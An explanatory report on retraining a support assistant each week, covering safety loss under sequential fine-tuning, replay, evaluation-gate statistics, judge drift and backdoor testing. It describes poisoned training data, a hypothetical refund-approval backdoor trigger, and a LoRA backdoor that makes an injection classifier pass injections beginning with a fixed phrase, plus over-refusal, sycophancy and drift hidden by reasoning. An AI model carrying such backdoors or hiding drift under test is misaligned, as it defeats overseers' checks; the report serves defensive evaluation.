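The company can start each week's training from last week's adapter or from the original base model. Starting from the adapter keeps what the model learned from earlier batches, along with any damage they caused.

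Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured how repeated updates affect safety in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained adapters one after another on code, German summaries and science questions, merging each into the model before training the next. Across the six possible orders, both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than at the start. Much of the variation depended on which task came last, so a safe result after one update is little evidence that the next will be safe. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that earlier defences address only a single round of training, not the damage that accumulates over several.

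Restarting avoids the accumulation, since every candidate is only one training run away from the base. However, the candidate learns only from the current training data. If the company corrects the returns policy in March and trains only on new conversations in April, the correction disappears unless April's batch includes it. Training on every batch so far would prevent this, but by the end of the year it would mean training on 1,040,000 conversations a week instead of 20,000. It is more practical to restart from the base and add a sample from an archive of earlier batches to the new data.

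### An adapter or all the weights

Adapters increased harmful compliance less than full fine-tuning did in Cao and colleagues' experiments. On the three instruction datasets, adapters raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, while full fine-tuning raised it to between 54% and 84%. Qwen3-8B started at 3.1% and rose to between 23% and 34% with adapters and between 41% and 71% with full fine-tuning. The two methods used different learning rates, so the gap may not come entirely from the number of weights trained.

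Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA limited the early damage but protected less as training data grew. With 20,000 examples a week, the company shouldn't rely on LoRA for safety.

With either method, the company has to test each trained candidate, not just approve the training recipe. Changing only the random seed typically shifted the harmful compliance rate by 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26.

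### Supervised training or reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised training on answers written by someone else. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry and tool use. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the results on six unrelated benchmarks. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's original benchmark performance. In maths, even small gains from supervised training came with sharp drops on those benchmarks.

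Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just produced. Training makes some of those answers more likely, but doesn't pull the model towards unfamiliar wording. They measure the difference with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer y:

D(new‖old) = Σ new(y) log[new(y)/old(y)]

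Suppose the support assistant answers a refund question correctly with wording A 30% of the time, correctly with wording B 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 60%. Rewarding correct answers moves it towards 75% A and 25% B, keeping the original ratio between the two wordings. At that split, its divergence from the original assistant is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If staff wrote all the training answers in wording B, supervised training would move the assistant towards 100% B, where the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30. The assistant would always answer correctly at either split, but Shenfeld and colleagues prove that 75/25 is the closest to the original of all the splits for which this is true.

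In a small image-classification experiment, this divergence on the new task explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, and a version that averages over the old model's answers explained 96%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, the version that averages over the old model's answers explained 71%. The experiments did not include frontier-scale models.

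The source of the answers seems to matter more than the algorithm. Supervised training caused about as little forgetting as GRPO when the answers were the model's own correct ones, or came from a model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to on-policy data, and suggests that sampling answers at the start of each pass through the data could give much of the benefit. This suits the support company, because most of its training answers come from last week's assistant. Answers rewritten by staff or another model are more likely to cause forgetting, so the company should use them only where the assistant's own answers are wrong.

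Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting even when the training questions stay the same. GRPO learns by comparing several answers to the same question, so a question provides no training signal when all the answers are right or all are wrong. The questions the model can learn from therefore change as the model changes. The model can slowly get worse at questions it once answered well, and if it stops producing any correct answers to a question, it gets no signal to relearn that question.

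Shen and colleagues tested the effect of this shifting selection by saving the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and using them for supervised training of fresh models, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order produced more unrecovered loss in all six settings. For a Llama model learning to code, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled.

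Neither study tested refusals. On-policy training also does not help if the reward is wrong, as with the simulated users who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement.

### Replay

Shen and colleagues tested replay by saving correct answers during reinforcement learning and training on some of them again at each step, favouring questions that had recently been difficult for the model. Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings. For the Qwen model trained on competition maths, it reduced the loss from 17.5 points to 4.5. It also reduced the attained gain from 28.2 points to 22.1, but raised the final success rate from 34.4% to 41.3%.

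The exception was a set of number puzzles. Without replay, the model lost very little of its earlier behaviour because it had stopped learning the puzzles early, at a success rate of 31.8%. With replay, it reached 58.6%.

When replay is meant to protect refusals, the training target makes a large difference. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 replay examples to every 5,000 task examples. Of these, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious, paired with helpful answers. They compared two ways of using them, which appear as separate terms in the training objective:

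loss = task loss + β × loss on the written answers + α × squared difference from the base model's outputs

With β = 1 and α = 0, the model learns the written answers. On average, this left Mistral's harmful compliance 51.1 points below the original model's but raised its refusals of harmless requests by 53.4 points. With β = 0 and α = 1, the model learns to match the original model's token scores on the same examples. This left harmful compliance 5.4 points below the original model's and refusals of harmless requests 5.1 points above.

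Scores on the three tasks hardly differed, so task tests alone would not have shown that the model refused far too much. Lookahead Defense reports a similar problem from mixing recorded refusals into ordinary training.

Matching the original outputs is therefore the better default for a company that already has a well-behaved reference model. This also preserves the model's faults, so the company needs written corrections for anything it wants to change.

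If a tenth of the company's 20,000 examples were replayed conversations, it would need 2,000 of them. The company should choose conversations that cover every important topic, including rare ones. It should also remove any that no longer apply, or the model will keep training on the old returns policy after the policy changes. If the company discovers a poisoned batch, it must remove that batch from the replay archive too.

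### Penalties for moving away from the incumbent

Another option is to penalise the model for moving away from earlier versions, with a penalty like Meta's. The difference between versions is usually measured by KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that this should reduce forgetting, but the evidence is mixed.

In Shen and colleagues' comparison, the penalty limited learning as well as forgetting. It worked fairly well for coding, where the starting model could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts. In maths, it left more unrecovered loss than replay did. At high learning rates, replay kept training stable, but the penalty did not reliably prevent it from collapsing. The penalty discourages useful changes along with harmful ones, and it protects only what the earlier model could do.

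The company also has to decide which earlier model to tie the penalty to. Tying it to last week's incumbent still allows gradual drift, while tying it to the fixed reference model also discourages improvements made since that model's release. Replay seems the better first choice, and the company can add a mild penalty if tests show that it helps.

### Pioneer Agent's update cycle

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that combines restarting, replay and strict acceptance rules. The researchers work for Fastino Labs, which sells such a system. The system trains three small models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and GLiNER2, which classifies text and finds names in it. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs the process.

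For a model already in use, the process has six steps:

1. The agent reads logged answers that a person or an automatic judge has marked right or wrong. It groups the failures by cause and sets aside those that training can't fix.
2. It writes new test inputs to check that each weakness is systematic.
3. It builds a training set of 40% to 60% corrected examples, 25% to 35% hard negatives and 10% to 20% replay. Hard negatives are inputs that look like a corrected example but need a different answer. The replay comes from the data used to train the deployed model, called the parent, and amounts to about 10% to 20% of that data.
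4. It trains from the original base model each time, not from the parent.
5. It tests the result on the failures, on a sample of answers that used to be correct, and on the previous round's test set. To pass, the model normally has to score at least 96% and may get no more than two previously correct answers wrong.
6. If a new attempt scores lower than the last one, the agent immediately returns to the previous data and settings. It does not add more data to compensate.

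Atreja and colleagues favour restarting training for a practical reason: the model's behaviour then depends on the current dataset and not on a series of earlier updates. Developers can trace a fault to that dataset, and they can restore the old behaviour by going back to an old dataset.

But restarting with so little replay works poorly over many rounds. If each round keeps a random 20% of the previous round's data, an example has only a 0.8% chance of remaining after three rounds. The support company should therefore replay examples from all its approved batches, not just the latest one.

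#### The synthetic-log benchmark

The team tested the system on AdaptFT-Bench, a benchmark it built by turning public datasets into simulated logs from a deployed model. In seven scenarios, the logs arrive in three stages of about 500 each. Some logs contain noise that leaves the correct answer unchanged, such as typos. Others are poisoned, for example by a false premise or a changed label, and the poisoned share rises from 15% to 25% and then 40%.

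The comparison method, naive retraining, trains once per stage on all the data. About 30% of the noisy failures get no correction, so the model learns from its own wrong answers. About half of the poisoned examples get a wrong correction.

On trivia questions, naive retraining finished 43 points behind the agent, at 33.1% against 76.1%. The paper's abstract reports this gap as a performance loss of up to 43 points, but naive retraining had started at 34.0%, so it lost less than one point. Its largest fall in the accuracy tables was on school maths with Qwen3-8B, from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first noisy stage. It then recovered slightly to 64.7%, while the agent rose from 75.9% to 81.2%. On science questions, naive retraining improved from 52.9% to 55.8%.

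The rules also favoured the agent, because it could keep its previous model whenever a new one did worse, while naive retraining had to deploy every new model.

In a more controlled test on school maths, every method had the correct answers, even for poisoned examples. The agent scored 72.2% on 572 test questions, compared with 71.2% for training only on clean data and about 64% for naive retraining. The agent's lead over clean-data training is only about six questions, so most of its gain over naive retraining came from leaving out bad examples. The lead was larger on questions the model had previously answered correctly, where the agent scored 86.2% and clean-data training scored 82.5%. None of these comparisons shows how much replay or restarting contributed.

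#### The intent-classification result

In another test, GLiNER2 sorted 2,999 customer requests into 30 categories and got 2,546 (84.9%) right. Many of the 453 errors were confusions between similar categories, such as changing the language and asking for a translation. The agent built 1,254 training examples around these confusions, and the new model got 450 of the 453 earlier failures (99.3%) right.

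The 84.9% and 99.3% scores are not directly comparable because the first covers all 2,999 requests and the second covers only the failures. In a sample of 198 previously correct answers, the new model kept 197. If that rate held for all previously correct answers, its overall score would be about 99.5%. The bigger problem is that the training data included corrected versions of the same failures, so the result shows that the model learned the corrections without losing much else, but not how well it would handle new requests.

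Reversion was useful in the next attempt, when the agent added 17 examples to fix two of the remaining errors and the score fell to 98.5%. The agent then went back to the earlier version. The whole run took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

### Certified regions of weights

With all these methods, the developer has to test whether the candidate has forgotten anything. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to guarantee in advance that an update will preserve a chosen property.

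They use "update mechanism" for any procedure that takes a model and new data and produces a change to the weights. Let θ be the current weights, M(θ, D′) the change produced by new data D′, and φ a measure of bad performance, such as the error rate. The mechanism is δ-safe if, for every possible dataset D′:

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

E is the average over inputs x and correct answers y from the task the developer wants to protect. Because the condition covers every possible dataset, it holds even if someone has poisoned the new data. The condition doesn't require the model to learn anything new, so a mechanism that never changes the weights is safe as long as the current model already meets the limit.

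To allow useful changes, the team looks for a box around the current weights, with a minimum and maximum for each weight, in which every possible model meets the limit. A program carries these ranges through the network to calculate the lowest and highest score each answer could get. It then assumes the worst case, in which the correct answer gets its lowest score and all the others get their highest. If performance is still good enough in that case, every model in the box meets the limit. The program enlarges the box while trying to stay within the limit, then checks the final box.

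Training can then use any method, because a final step, called projection, moves the updated weights back into the box. If the box allows a weight to be between 0.45 and 0.60 and training changes it to 0.70, projection sets it to 0.60. To protect several tasks, the developer keeps the weights in the region where the tasks' boxes overlap.

The certificate also needs a margin for error, because the developer measures performance on a limited number of test cases. With 2,000 cases not used to choose the box, and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20/4,000), or about 2.7 percentage points. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, the worst-case error rate measured on those cases could be at most 7.3%.

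The team tested the method on handwritten digits (Split-MNIST) and small photographs (Split-CIFAR10), with new classes arriving two at a time. It also tested hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis in several languages. Accuracy was often similar to that of established methods for reducing forgetting, though the minimum accuracy the method guaranteed was usually lower than the accuracy measured. Learning two digit-recognition tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

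For the language tests, the team certified only a single linear layer, trained on fixed numerical representations of text from existing models. The calculated ranges become less precise as networks get deeper and wider, so in a large model the box might leave the early layers almost no room to change. Nobody has shown that the method gives useful guarantees for frontier-size models, or for an adapter like the support company's, which changes many layers and generates free text.

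The company could more realistically use it for a small classifier that decides which conversations go to a human. Even then, a guarantee about accuracy on refund requests would cover only requests like those in the test data. It would not cover complaints about couriers or a new kind of refund request, and it would not rule out a backdoor whose trigger is too rare to affect average accuracy.

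## Setting the held-out evaluation gate

Nobody can yet guarantee that training has left a language model's old behaviour intact, so the support company has to test each candidate model. It should fix the evaluation gate's pass marks before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to set them low enough to pass a week's work.

### What the gate tests

The gate has to cover the skill the update should improve, the skills the incumbent model already has, safety, and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

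| Test | Support example | If the candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | Questions about the new returns policy | Block |
| Regression | Cancellations, refunds and parcel tracking | Block |
| Safety | A request for another customer's address | Block |
| Over-refusal | "How do I kill my subscription?" | Block |
| Small topics | Gift cards, warranty claims | Inform |
| Style and speed | Length, emoji, response time | Inform |
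| General benchmarks | School maths, general knowledge | Inform |

A test should block release only if failing it would justify keeping the current model for another week and the test has enough prompts to distinguish a real drop in performance from noise. Results from the other tests go to whoever decides on release.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, frozen set of regression tests that cover core workflows and past failures. The developer reruns them whenever the model, the prompt template, the retrieval system or the main documents change. The new answers must not contain new factual errors or weaker refusals, but their wording can differ from the old answers.

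An average score can't replace these cases because it can hide losses, as it did in Shen and colleagues' maths training. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) found that tests grouped by type of risk can reveal losses that overall scores miss. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no single measure, such as the new model's confidence, predicts which answers an update will break, so the only dependable check is to run the cases again.

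Safety and over-refusal tests belong together because a model can pass the safety tests by refusing every prompt, or the over-refusal tests by refusing none. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training made two models resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they then refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked risky. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names two public benchmarks of such prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench. The company should add its own prompts, such as a customer's report that a blender "exploded".

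The company should also run the safety tests in every reasoning setting it uses. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on 6,000 answers to medical questions, three-quarters of them subtly harmful, and tested it by offering it resources or access that its task didn't require. When the model reasoned before answering, it turned these offers down about as often as a version trained only on correct answers, but with reasoning switched off, it turned them down 30 percentage points less often. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the change. If the company shortens reasoning at busy times to save money, customers could see behaviour that didn't appear in tests with full reasoning.

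There is little published evidence from working gates. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports 38 runs over four weeks, of which the gate approved 36 and flagged two for rollback. No approved version failed a later run, but the later runs used the same gate, so any fault it could not detect would have been missed again. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy had also passed its evaluations.

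### The margin and the number of prompts

A non-inferiority margin is the largest drop in performance that the company will tolerate. The company should base it on the harm that such a drop would cause. If the test prompts represent the assistant's traffic, each percentage point equals 10,000 conversations a week, so a margin of 2 points allows up to 20,000 more bad answers a week. The company might accept that for questions about opening hours but not for questions about refunds.

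The number of prompts depends on how small a loss the test has to find. Suppose the incumbent answers 90% of prompts correctly and the company wants to detect a fall to 88%. It wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each model answers different prompts, the number per model is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

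Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and δ is their difference. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution, for a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The result is 6.18 × (0.0900 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,000 prompts.

It is much cheaper to give both models the same prompts, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. What matters is d, the share of prompts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong:

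n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

If the candidate breaks 4% of the answers and fixes 2%, d is 6% and the formula gives 6.18 × 0.0596 / 0.0004, or about 920 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison wherever possible and gives a general version of the formula.

These 920 prompts can support two different release rules. One blocks the candidate only if its fall is statistically significant, which lets it get up to 12 fewer answers right than the incumbent. This rule stops 5% of harmless candidates but releases 20% of those that are really 2 points worse. The other rule requires evidence that the loss is smaller than the margin m:

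observed change − 1.645 × √(d/n) ≥ −m

With a 2-point margin, the candidate passes if it gets at most six fewer answers right than the incumbent. This non-inferiority test releases 5% of candidates that are really 2 points worse, but it holds back 20% of those that are as good as the incumbent. To get both error rates down to 5%, the company would need about 1,600 prompts. A 1-point margin with the original error rates would require about 3,700.

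The non-inferiority rule is the right one for a gate, because a rule that blocks only proven harm lets more bad candidates through when the test has fewer prompts and fewer losses are statistically significant. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated a candidate that was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed on one of 32 topics, with 512 test examples per topic. A gate that blocked only proven harm released it in 99.7% of trials, and a non-inferiority gate in 2.6%. A gate that only compared the observed averages with the tolerance released it in 41%.

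All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. Several prompts from one customer's conversation, or several wordings of one question, carry less information than the same number from different customers. On a public reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Such a test needs nine times as many questions to reach the precision that independent questions would give. The company can avoid most of this problem by taking one prompt per customer.

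Random variation in the answers also adds noise. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, would reduce it, but the company would then be testing different behaviour from what customers see. Miller recommends averaging several answers to each prompt instead. In one worked example with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

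Safety tests are often far too small for the conclusions that developers draw from them. The smallest fall in the refusal rate that Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points. Because precision improves with the square root of the number of prompts, detecting a 5-point fall would take 170 to 760 prompts. The company should also set an absolute limit, since a candidate can match an unsafe incumbent. If the candidate refuses all of 300 harmful requests, the company can be 95% confident that it complies with fewer than 1% of requests of that kind, because a model that complied with 1% would have a just under 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of refusing all 300.

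Before relying on the gate, the company should run the incumbent against itself, which ought to show no difference. Kaplan did this with 40 model setups. On the self-interest questions, two of them showed a significant difference, which is what chance would produce. However, the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. That is more than the 2-point margin, so the company should run the incumbent and the candidate on the same server in the same session.

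### Many tests and many candidates

Adding tests makes a gate more thorough but also produces more false alarms. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one stops a harmless candidate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and a company that ran such a gate every week would soon start ignoring it.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each test then has a rate of 0.25%, and the overall rate is just under 5%. But real losses become harder to detect. With 920 paired prompts, the chance of detecting a 2-point fall drops from 80% to 37%, and returning to 80% would take about 2,000 prompts per test.

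Holm's method loses less power. It sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least that bad if nothing had changed. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which suits results that only inform a decision. The Python library in *evalci* (2026) applies either correction to every comparison, including any the user might not want to report.

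Non-inferiority tests need no such correction if the candidate has to pass all of them. A harmful candidate is really worse by more than the margin on at least one test, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, however many others there are. But each added test makes a good candidate less likely to pass them all. If an unchanged candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Raising that to 80% would take about 2,300 prompts per test, or 46,000 altogether. With five blocking tests, it would take about 1,700 per test, or 8,500 altogether. The problem is less severe in practice because real tests overlap, but it is still a strong reason to have few blocking tests and use the rest only for information.

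If the company trains several candidate adapters and releases any that passes, a bad one may get through by luck, and the risk grows with the number it tries. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance, each with its own test results. Choosing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error among the candidates reduced this to 3.0% but made each test harder to pass. The company can avoid these stricter tests by picking one candidate with separate development data and running only that one through the gate.

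If the candidate fails, the company should keep the incumbent. Adjusting the candidate and testing it again on the same prompts would give it another chance to pass by luck. An underpowered gate is safe, but it also blocks real improvements. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues kept the old model in every run because they had only about 36 test examples per digit, even though one set of updates had improved average accuracy.

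### Losses that add up

If a gate compares each candidate only with the incumbent, small losses can accumulate across updates. With weekly updates, a 1-point margin would allow the support assistant to drop 52 points in a year, from 90% to 38%.

It wouldn't fall that far in practice, because a candidate that is a full point worse passes only 5% of the time. But with 3,700 paired prompts, a candidate that is only 0.3 points worse has a 54% chance of passing. If every week's candidate were like that, about 28 would pass in a year and the assistant would lose about 8 points.

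Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. They simulated a manufacturer whose updates each lowered one measure of accuracy by 2.5 points and raised another by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each update was within the 5-point margin, so a policy that compared each update only with the last approved version eventually accepted a model that was much worse on both measures.

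Comparing candidates only with the original version also did badly. When the simulated updates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better, this policy approved almost everything, because even the worse versions still beat the original. The policies that worked required a candidate to be acceptable when compared with every version approved so far.

The company can get most of this protection by testing each candidate against both the incumbent and a fixed reference model. A 2-point margin against the reference limits the total loss across all weekly updates. It would also expose the slow fall in refusals described earlier, since a loss of 0.3 points a week exceeds 2 points by the seventh week. The comparison needs more prompts as the candidate's answers diverge from the reference's. If the two models disagree on 10% of prompts instead of 6%, detecting a 2-point difference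 takes about 1,500 prompts.

A reference that never changes eventually becomes too easy to match. If the assistant improves from 90% to 94%, a two-point margin set against the old 90% would still let it fall to 88%. The company should therefore adopt a new reference from time to time, but only when tests show that it is better than the old one. Feng and colleagues use this rule for what they call benchmark models.

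If each bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the company will release an average of 2.6 bad models a year in the worst case, where all 52 weekly candidates are bad. It can reduce this number by using a stricter significance level each week, but it then needs more test prompts.

### How a held-out set wears out

Test prompts stop being a fair test once information about them reaches the candidate. This can easily happen by accident in a product that trains on its own conversations.

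Suppose the company splits a week's conversations at random and keeps 1,000 for testing. Many customers write several times about the same problem, so 300 of the test conversations closely resemble ones in the training batch. The incumbent would get 90% of new problems right and the candidate only 88%. But the candidate gets 98% of those 300 conversations right because it has trained on similar ones. Its total is 294 + 616 = 910, compared with the incumbent's 900, so it appears 1 point better even though it is 2 points worse on new problems.

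The company can prevent this by splitting the data by customer. It could permanently assign 5% of customers to a test group and never train on their conversations. This leaves about 47,500 rated conversations a week for training, which is plenty for a batch of 20,000. The assignment has to be permanent because replay can bring old conversations back into training months later. The test prompts should come from all 50,000 of the group's weekly conversations, including unrated ones, since customers who rate answers aren't typical.

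It should also split by time. An incident such as the lost lorry-load of parcels brings in similar questions from customers in both groups. A candidate trained on that week's conversations would do well on the same week's test prompts without being any better at handling the next incident. Training on conversations up to Sunday and testing on those from Monday and Tuesday gives a more realistic result.

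Near-duplicates can also enter through purchased or model-written data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studied training examples that state the same task as a test item in different words, which a search for exact copies won't find. Training on rewordings of some items in a benchmark could also raise scores on its other items, but mostly didn't help on related benchmarks. So deleting the affected test items may not correct the score. A better check is a second test set from another source, such as questions written by support staff. If scores rise only on the main set, contamination is a likely cause.

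#### Repeated use of the same prompts

A test set can become less reliable with reuse even if none of its prompts leak into training. When developers see that a candidate failed, they change the next one in response, and over many rounds they select changes that happen to suit those prompts. Two papers from 2015 began to work out how to limit this.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method called Thresholdout. Instead of using the held-out set directly, developers submit each model to a program that compares its training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, the program reports only that. If they differ by too much, it returns a score with random noise added. Each reply reveals little about the held-out set, so developers can test a very large number of models before they overfit to it, as long as the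 two scores rarely differ by too much.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses competitions in which people submit models repeatedly. Its algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so contestants can't learn from small random differences. With ordinary published scores, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions k, but with the Ladder it grows only with the cube root of log k. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the possible error by 10 with ordinary scores and by about 1.4 with the Ladder.

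These are worst-case results, but Blum and Hardt found little overfitting when they examined a real competition. A company whose developers aren't trying to beat the gate will probably be closer to the competition than to the worst case, although automated agents that tune training runs could use up a test set much faster than people do.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) turned the theory into a routine for replacing test sets. The system calculates how many labelled examples a test needs and raises an alarm when developers have used the set too often. The testing team then supplies a new set, and the developers can use the old one to build new models. To measure accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability, the basic method needs about 46,000 labels for one model. For 32 models, it needs about 63,000 if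 the developers never see the results and about 157,000 if they see whether each model passed.

The last figure is so high because 32 pass-or-fail results can occur in 2³² different sequences, and the guarantee has to cover the models that developers might build after any of them. For H models, an error tolerance ε and a failure probability f, the formula is:

n = [ln(1/f) + H × ln 2] / 2ε²

Suppose the support company wants to measure accuracy to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, for 13 weekly candidates. It needs about 15,000 labelled prompts if the developers see each result and 7,000 if they don't. At one minute per label, the smaller set takes about 117 hours of staff time each quarter. Renggli and colleagues describe ways to reduce the number of labels needed for common kinds of test, and a paired comparison also requires fewer labels.

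It is sensible to keep two evaluation sets. The regression cases stay fixed so that results are comparable over the years, and developers can see them. The company hides the main held-out set from developers and replaces it every quarter. Developers learn only whether a candidate passed, while a separate person sees the scores. In the week of the replacement, the company should run the incumbent and the reference model on both the old and new held-out sets, because the new prompts may be harder. It also has to correct or remove any prompt whose right answer has changed, such as a question about the old returns policy.

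### Errors of model judges

Staff cannot grade thousands of free-text answers a week, so a model usually grades them. Its grading mistakes change the size of the loss that the gate measures.

Suppose a judge approves 95% of correct answers but also 20% of wrong ones. If the incumbent is right 90% of the time, its score is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 87.5%. A candidate that is right 88% of the time scores 86.0%. The measured loss is 1.5 points when the real loss is 2, so a 2-point margin on the judge's scores would permit a real loss of about 2.7 points.

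*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes having people label a sample of the same answers to measure both of the judge's rates. If the judge approves a share t of correct answers and a share w of wrong ones, a score s corresponds to a true accuracy of:

(s − w) / (t − w)

For the candidate, this is (0.86 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 88%. However, only about 60 of 500 labelled answers from this candidate would be wrong, so the estimate of w would have a margin of error of about 10 points. That alone makes the corrected accuracy uncertain by 1.6 points, nearly the whole margin. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail test that combines many judge scores with a small human-labelled set.

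The error is worse if the judge is more lenient with one model than the other. Suppose training has taught the candidate a confident style, and the judge now approves 30% of its wrong answers. The candidate's score rises to 87.2%, which hides most of the 2-point loss. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that one calibration sample works for both models, and warns that a small remaining bias can reverse the result when the models are nearly tied. The gate's judge should also be a different model from any that supplied rewards or filtered the batch, because the candidate may have learned to produce answers that those models favor.

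Studies disagree about how much noise judges add, largely because they measure different things. When Kaplan had the same judge grade 600 answers twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons. Kaplan concludes that extra questions improve precision more than a better judge would. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also counted the effects of changing the judge or rewording its prompt, and found that ordinary standard errors were then 53% to 70% too small. A company that keeps one judge and one prompt can detect changes precisely, but it shouldn't treat the score as the assistant's true accuracy.

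Human checks are most useful where the judge gives the two models different verdicts. With 920 prompts and 6% disagreement, there are about 55 such cases, and staff can read them all in an afternoon. They should also read a random sample of the rest, since the judge may have approved both answers when only the incumbent's was right.

#### When the judge itself changes

A new version of the judge can change every score while the assistant stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of judge versions on essay marking. Each change of version made the marks measurably stricter or more lenient, in no consistent direction. Even a small change to the judge's prompt can count as an update. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated an update by telling the same judge model to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt.

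Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested judges on research proposals and separated three kinds of change, each of which needs a different response:

| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All scores move up or down | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| The order of answers changes | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Grade everything again or keep the old judge |
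| The judge stops telling answers apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The Mistral judge still wrote a specific, sensible explanation for each score, so reading its explanations would not have revealed the fault. It also worked normally on code reviews, so the company has to test a new judge on support conversations.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of good, bad and ordinary examples. They reject it if more than half its scores are identical or if it barely separates good examples from bad ones. They then check whether the old and new versions' rankings of the examples agree less than either version's own rankings do when it grades them twice. If the ranking holds but more than 10% of the pass-or-fail verdicts change, they convert the scores. These thresholds are a proposal, and the team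 set them after seeing much of its data.

Conversion is too imprecise for the support company's gate, which is meant to detect a 2-point loss. When Zhang and Yang switched their judge from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions disagreed on 33% of pass-or-fail verdicts in a larger set of proposals, and conversion reduced this only to 19%. The company should therefore keep the same version of the judge for as long as it can. When it has to switch, the new judge should grade the saved answers of the incumbent, the reference model and the candidate, so that every comparison uses scores from a single judge.

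## Testing the trained model or adapter for backdoors

A candidate can pass the evaluation gate and still contain a backdoor, because the test prompts almost never include the trigger. Suppose an attacker has taught the support assistant to approve any refund when a message contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in 20 of the week's 1,000,000 conversations. The chance that 920 random test prompts include at least one of those messages is 1.8%, and one wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.1 points. If the attacker waits until after the release to use the phrase, the test prompts won't include it and the gate can't detect the backdoor.

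Ordinary accuracy doesn't fall either. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a small Qwen model to classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input. With 546 clean training examples, the adapter classified 95.7% of test prompts correctly. Adding 25 poisoned examples left accuracy at 95.7%, but the adapter now labelled every injection harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard.

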